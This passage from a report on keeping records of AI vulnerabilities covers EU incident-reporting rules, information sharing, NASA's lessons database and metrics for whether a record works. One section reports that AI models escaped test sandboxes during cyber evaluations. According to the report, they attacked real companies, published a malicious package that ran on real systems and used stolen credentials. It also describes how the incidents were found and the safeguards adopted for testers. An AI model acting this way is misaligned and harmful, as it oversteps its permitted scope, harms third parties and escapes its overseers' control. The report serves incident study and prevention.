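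A report under the code also has different contents from an entry in the record. The report includes the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the corrective actions and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). An entry could supply most of this, but the next designer also needs the review question, the rejected fixes and the regression test, which aren't on that list.

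Deadlines can also force a company to name a cause before it understands the failure, though Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. The code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies that follow the code must also keep the documents for at least five years, so they shouldn't delete an entry's files when they retire it.

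Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, even during its own investigation. Saving an isolated copy of the system before any change would preserve the evidence, and the team also needs an unfixed copy to check its regression test.

If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, EU law requires the original provider to inform it of "known limitations and failure modes", which gives the company's designers direct knowledge of failures. A provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses is exempt. The duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, and providers that already keep a record will find it much easier to meet.

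### Sharing between organisations

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards and repairing their own systems.

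Forum members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements, but gives no figures or examples of repaired products. A designer at a member company might benefit from a better filter or a new test without seeing the original report. Writer, Mistral and Salesforce all had the image leak, but none is a member. The agreement also covers only risks unique to frontier AI, so an ordinary image leak might not qualify.

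Anyone can submit an incident to MITRE's incident-sharing scheme, which launched in October 2024. IT Brew (2024) reports that organisations that do so can join a group that receives anonymised data on other incidents. MITRE (2024) emphasises details of the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. It based the report format on an existing standard for cybersecurity data, so security software can process the reports. Designers can learn which attacks are happening in real products, but they may still have to work out the fix themselves. Anonymising a report may also remove the product details that would explain the incident's cause.

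The AI Incident Database is public. It collects reports, many from the news, of harm or near-harm involving AI, and groups those about the same event. A designer can use it to find harms that security teams tend to overlook, such as discrimination or dangerous advice, but journalists rarely know which component failed or how the company fixed it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that also draws on news coverage. An AI system wrote the summary and classification in its entry on the SearchLeak attack, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*. The entry classifies SearchLeak as an incident with realised harm, on the grounds that Microsoft patched it "after being exploited", but gives no evidence that anyone except the researchers used the attack. A designer who counted such entries without reading the underlying articles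 could badly misjudge which risks matter most. These classifications may become more influential, since the European Commission wants its approach to Article 73 to align with the monitor.

### From OpenAI's disclosure to Anthropic's search

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which had found three incidents by July 24.

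In each incident, Claude was looking for a secret planted in a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

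Anthropic checked whether a model had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. A search limited to OpenAI's technique would have found nothing, because OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, whereas Claude used an open connection.

The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and even a random 10% sample would have missed all six runs 53% of the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

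In the first search, the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these tests in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones the search would miss.

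Anthropic also revised its account of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. An entry written in July would have needed a new cause by September, which is a good reason to date each explanation and keep the old ones.

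Anthropic shared more detail with METR than with the public. It published the Mythos 5 transcript and in July held back the others to protect the affected organisations. METR got wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first agreement with METR runs for eight weeks.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then asked the organisations running the tests to commit to new practices. These practices apply to tests of models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

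| Problem | Practice |
|---|---|
| A test environment was open to the internet without anyone realising | Block every outside connection except the one to the model, and verify this before each evaluation |
| OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw | Before the evaluation, have the model look for ways to escape, without internet access and under close supervision |
| Models that couldn't reach their target looked for others | Confirm that the task can be solved |
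| The prompts set no limits on where to search | List the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries |
| Nobody stopped the attacks while they were happening | Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves the permitted scope |

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model may mistake real websites for part of the exercise.

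Clearer prompts probably help some models more than others. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 continued even when Anthropic made the environment look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is still far too often to rely on the prompt alone.

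Blocking the network is the stronger protection, but some tests need internet access. In a separate test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. When a test needs a connection, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

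## Whether such records prevent recurrence, and why many go unused

No published study seems to have measured whether keeping records of AI vulnerabilities prevents them from recurring. The closest long-studied comparison is NASA's Lessons Learned Information System, a database of what went right and wrong on past projects. NASA put it online in the mid-1990s, and government auditors examined it twice, ten years apart, with discouraging results both times.

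### NASA's database

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in late 1999, was designed without the ability to send data during its descent, even though NASA had already learned from the failure of its 1992 Mars Observer mission that such data is important at critical moments. The data wouldn't have saved the lander, which probably shut down its engines too early, but it could have helped investigators establish the cause.

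After these losses, Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, whether NASA was applying its own lessons. GAO's *NASA* (2002) reports on a survey of all 192 NASA programme and project managers, of whom 115 replied. NASA required managers to consult its lessons database throughout a project and to contribute to it. But 27% hadn't known it existed, and 43% had submitted nothing in the past two years. Just over half found its lessons useful less than a quarter of the time.

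The database held more than 900 lessons on topics ranging from management to technical faults, and one official said it took about two weeks to review them. Managers complained that they had to search through irrelevant lessons and had no time set aside for it. Some also feared that admitting a mistake would damage their careers. They learned mostly from engineering reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues, so they knew their own centre's lessons much better than those of other centres. The invented company's email team had the same problem.

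NASA agreed with most of GAO's criticisms. It set up a 38-person team, which drafted a strategy in 2002 that NASA never finalised. It also improved the search function and let people submit lessons in more formats. But in 2007 it stopped requiring managers to supply lessons throughout a project and required them only at the end, when people who knew about the early decisions might have left.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 missions launched between 2005 and 2011. Sixteen had used the database, 12 had contributed to it and only six called it useful. One manager found nothing useful but said the team could say it had "checked this box."

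More money didn't reliably produce more lessons. From 2008 to 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, though some of its money paid for agency-wide activities. The Inspector General questioned whether the system was worth its annual cost of about $750,000. NASA's chief engineer thought it was, citing monthly usage figures. The chief engineer also promised to appoint a chief knowledge officer and have a new strategy by March 2013.

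Neither audit compared failure rates between projects that used the database and projects that didn't. The audits are good evidence that people neglected the lessons, but they don't show whether the lessons helped those who read them. The six satisfied managers searched the database periodically and built what they found into their engineering practices, but six missions would be far too few to show whether this reduced problems.

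### Forgetting in industry and remembering in aviation

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who spent 38 years at the British company ICI, argued that industrial accidents happen because companies don't use the knowledge they have. Mellin and Bond, in *Learning Lessons from Accidents*, quote his explanation that "individuals learn but they leave the organisation, taking their knowledge with them". An ICI safety newsletter, republished by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes discussions of accidents up to fifty years old. Similar accidents had happened ten or more years after the original ones, when the staff had changed.

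Such repeats still happen. CCPS's *Are We Reliving Past Incidents?* (2014), a bulletin from an industry safety centre, describes a carbon filter that ignited vapour in a tank at a Norwegian plant. Almost the same thing had happened at a storage terminal in Savannah, Georgia, in 1995. But staff at the Norwegian plant may never have heard of the Savannah accident, so this may not be a case of forgetting. Kletz and CCPS also chose these accidents because they were repeats, and nobody can compile a matching list of accidents that were prevented because someone remembered an earlier one.

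Staff turnover explains only some of the AI cases. Rehberger reported the image leak in NotebookLM only a month after Google said it had fixed Bard, and few people could have left in that time. It seems more likely that the knowledge never reached the NotebookLM team. Turnover will probably matter more as AI products get older.

In Human Factors 101's *Remembering Trevor Kletz* (2020), a former British safety regulator writes that many companies send out newsletters and alerts about an accident and believe they have learned from it, but that something has to change, such as the equipment, so that the accident can't happen again. This applies to both problems. For the image leak, the change would be the shared display component, which works even if nobody remembers why the company built it.

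Aviation is the usual example of an industry that learns from its accidents. A contributor to The Chemical Engineer writes that they are very rarely repeated, but this is an outsider's opinion, not a measurement. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Flying has become much safer since then, but engines, simulators, and warnings of nearby terrain and aircraft have also improved, so the fall in accidents can't show how much the reports contributed. The number of reports can't show this either, because it depends on how willing people are to send them.

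Aviation also has the advantage that regulators can order every operator of an aircraft type to make a repair. NASA's lessons had much less force, and six of its ten centres didn't even cross-reference them to their engineering standards. An AI company can copy aviation here without a regulator by refusing to release any product that lacks a required fix.

### Why people stop using a record

NASA's managers neglected the database even when rules required them to use it, so a similar rule at an AI company may lead reviewers to do little more than tick boxes. A design review form that shows the relevant entries and asks the reviewer to answer each question in a sentence would be better. A reviewer is less likely to write "The preview service cannot reach the internal network" without checking than to write "yes", although a hurried reviewer could still copy an old answer.

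Mellin and Bond doubted that engineers would routinely look up past accidents. They proposed that design software do it for them, as a word processor underlines misspelt words. An engineer specifying a distillation column for ethylene oxide would see both terms underlined in red, because such columns have exploded before. For AI products, the build system could detect a new tool or display component and attach the matching entries to the change. The proposal comes with no results, and engineers would probably switch off a system that underlined too much.

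Searching by what a feature can do won't help if most entries match every assistant. A reviewer who gets 60 entries, 50 of them irrelevant, is in much the same position as the NASA managers. Reviewers should therefore mark the entries that didn't apply. If an entry keeps coming up and never applies, its pattern is too broad or it has the wrong tags.

Vague lessons are easier to write and approve because they offend nobody. An official at NASA's training academy told GAO that its courses used generic lessons, such as better communication, that would apply to any programme. An engineer can agree with such a lesson, or with an AI equivalent such as "Validate model output," without changing anything. General security principles also didn't measurably help coding agents in Guo and colleagues' experiment, so this weakness isn't limited to human readers.

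NASA's database had an administrator, but that person had other duties and did little more than keep the system running. Nobody reviewed lessons again after they were entered. AI companies may find it harder to keep the names of record owners current, because their teams and products change quickly. Software can check the names against the staff directory every month and send any entry without a current owner to the head of the product, who has to appoint a new one.

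An entry can become wrong when a company switches to a new model. The old attack may stop working, and engineers who try it will then start to distrust the whole record. It is more dangerous if the new model lacks a fix that was trained into the old one and the entry is still marked "fixed". The company should automatically mark every result from the old model as "not yet tested on the current model", and can remove each mark once the test is finished. Conditions that concern only the application code, such as a ban on loading outside images, usually need no change.

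### Fixes that never arrive

People also lose interest in a record full of well-known weaknesses that nobody fixes. The most detailed figures on this come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a customer's systems. According to Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), testers rated 32% of AI findings as high risk, compared with 12% for other kinds of system. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* adds that customers had resolved 38.4% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of system, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data.

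Cobalt's description of the comparison is slightly inaccurate. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses the same data, gives 12% as the rate across all tests, including those of AI systems. This makes little difference, because if AI accounted for one finding in twenty, the rate for everything else would be about 11%.

The share of serious AI findings that customers resolved has risen from 21% a year earlier. The median time to resolve one also rose, from 19 to 36 days, which Cobalt attributes to teams finishing the easy repairs and starting on harder ones. That may be right, but closing a batch of old, simple findings would also raise the median.

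Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* gives three reasons for the unfinished repairs: few people understand both security and AI, most AI projects are new, and some fixes depend on the model's supplier. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer mostly blames flaws inside models, which customers often can't repair. This is true of some failures, but a customer who can't retrain a model can still stop its own program from loading images. If an entry wrongly says the fix belongs in the model, a team may wait for the supplier when it could make the repair itself.

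Managers may not know how much remains unfixed. In a survey for the same research, 57% of executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, while only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. A company should mark an entry "fixed" only after the linked test passes, not on a manager's word.

The data covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, but all of them were Cobalt's customers. They may take security more seriously than most companies or have had particular reasons to worry. Cobalt also benefits if AI products look dangerous, since it recommends more testing of them. Cyentia's separate analysis makes a counting error less likely, but can't correct for who bought the tests or how Cobalt's testers rated their findings. The figures are reasonable evidence that these customers left serious AI findings open more often than other serious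 findings. They don't give the rate for AI products in general or show how often repaired flaws came back.

### Measuring whether the record works

GAO advised NASA to track the effectiveness of its lessons with objective measures. NASA counted searches and visits to the database, but not how often anyone applied a lesson. An AI company can learn more from these four measures:

- **Recurrence rate:** new findings that match an existing attack pattern, divided by all new findings.
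- **Test coverage:** the share of entries with a working regression test, meaning one that fails when someone switches off the fix.
- **Recording time:** the median number of days from a finding to its finished entry.
- **Design effect:** the share of design reviews in which an entry led to a change.

The table covers two years at the invented company, and all its numbers are invented. In both years, the recurrence rate counts only patterns that were in the record when the first year began. At the start of the second year, the company switched from searching the record by product name to searching it by what a feature can do.

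| Measure (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New findings | 40 | 30 |
| Matches that staff noticed at the time | 10 | 10 |
| Recurrence rate as first reported | 10/40 = 25% | 10/30 = 33% |
| Matches using the new search for both years | 16 | 10 |
| Corrected recurrence rate | 16/40 = 40% | 10/30 = 33% |
| Recurrences discovered after release | 9 | 3 |
| Test coverage | 18/30 = 60% | 36/45 = 80% |
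| Median recording time | 21 days | 6 days |
| Design effect | 4/20 = 20% | 9/25 = 36% |

Recurrence fell from 40% to 33% after the new search was introduced, although the reported figures showed a rise from 25% to 33%. The reported first-year rate was too low because staff had missed six matches and filed them as new kinds of attack. They corrected it to 40% by searching that year's findings again with the new method. Recurrences in released products, which matter more to customers, also fell, from nine to three.

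With counts this small, the fall from 40% to 33% could easily be due to chance. The company should also report how many hours its red team worked, because a team that tests half as much will usually find fewer recurrences.

The restriction to old patterns matters because a growing record gives new findings more patterns to match. An empty record has a recurrence rate of zero, which is not evidence that the company's systems are safe. The fixed list will become outdated over several years, so the company will need to start a new one and calculate the rate with both lists for at least one year.

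The other measures are also easy to misread. A team can raise test coverage by deleting entries that have no test, and shorten recording time by writing worse entries. The design effect may fall for a good reason, since reviewers will have less to change once teams use shared components. A fall is worrying if the red team keeps finding recorded weaknesses in designs that reviewers approved.

### The case against keeping a record

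A critic could argue that AI models change too fast for records of past failures to be much use. A jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another released months later, and the new model will have weaknesses that nobody has recorded. The company also has to pay engineers to write entries, repair tests and follow up with owners. If other companies can match Anthropic's automated red-teaming, they might do better to attack each new product from scratch and spend the rest of the money on safer components.

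A record may also make reviewers less observant. A reviewer with five questions to answer may stop looking for problems after the fifth, even if the new feature has a weakness that isn't on the list. The NASA manager's remark about checking a box shows how a search can become a formality. It doesn't show that the search made anyone overlook a new problem, and there seems to be no direct evidence on whether this happens in AI design reviews.

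The image leak is the best counterexample to the argument about speed. It persisted through several generations of models because the weakness was in the program around them, so a 2023 entry describing that weakness would still have been useful in 2026.

The case against keeping records is stronger for jailbreaks, because the wording of the prompts goes out of date. A company that stores thousands of old prompts without retesting them is probably wasting its time. It could keep a small set to detect regressions and put more effort into new attacks. Automated attacks can't fully replace the record, though, because they need a working product, which doesn't exist yet at design review.

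The risk of checklist thinking is harder to dismiss. Reviewers can guard against it by writing down their own concerns before they see any entries. This takes perhaps ten minutes per review, and the company can later check whether reviewers still find weaknesses that aren't in the record.

### A comparison between teams

A large company could measure the effect of its record by randomly choosing half its product teams to use it in design review for the first year. The other teams would have reviews of the same length and use the same general rules for agents, but wouldn't see the record until the second year. If they had no reviews, the experiment would also measure the benefit of reviews in general.

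The two groups need different reviewers, because anyone who has read the record will remember it in later reviews. The company should also assign reviewers to the groups at random, or the more experienced ones may all end up in one group.

Teams without the record might build a known flaw into a product. To avoid exposing customers to this extra risk, testers must check every feature in both groups against all recorded patterns before release, and the company must repair whatever they find. These checks also provide the experiment's main result, the share of features that still contained a recorded weakness after design review. Testers should spend the same time on each feature without knowing which group it came from.

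Suppose 25% of features designed without the record contain a recorded weakness, and 10% of those designed with it do. The company would need about 100 features in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Features from the same team tend to resemble each other, so the company would need more. With five features per team and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 140 features from 28 teams.

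Only a large company has 56 product teams, but a study of that size is possible, since Microsoft's red team has tested more products than that. Smaller companies could pool their results if they agreed on the same patterns and testing methods. They could also have reviewers examine old designs, as in the trial proposed for new staff, though that would show only whether reviewers spot a weakness, not whether teams remove it.

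The testers should also spend part of their time looking for weaknesses that aren't in the record. If teams with the record have fewer old weaknesses but more new ones, the worry about checklist thinking is justified. The company should decide before the experiment how to weigh old weaknesses against new ones. It should also count the hours each group spends on reviews and repairs, because a small reduction in recurrence might not be worth a large delay, especially if a shared component could achieve the same reduction with less work.
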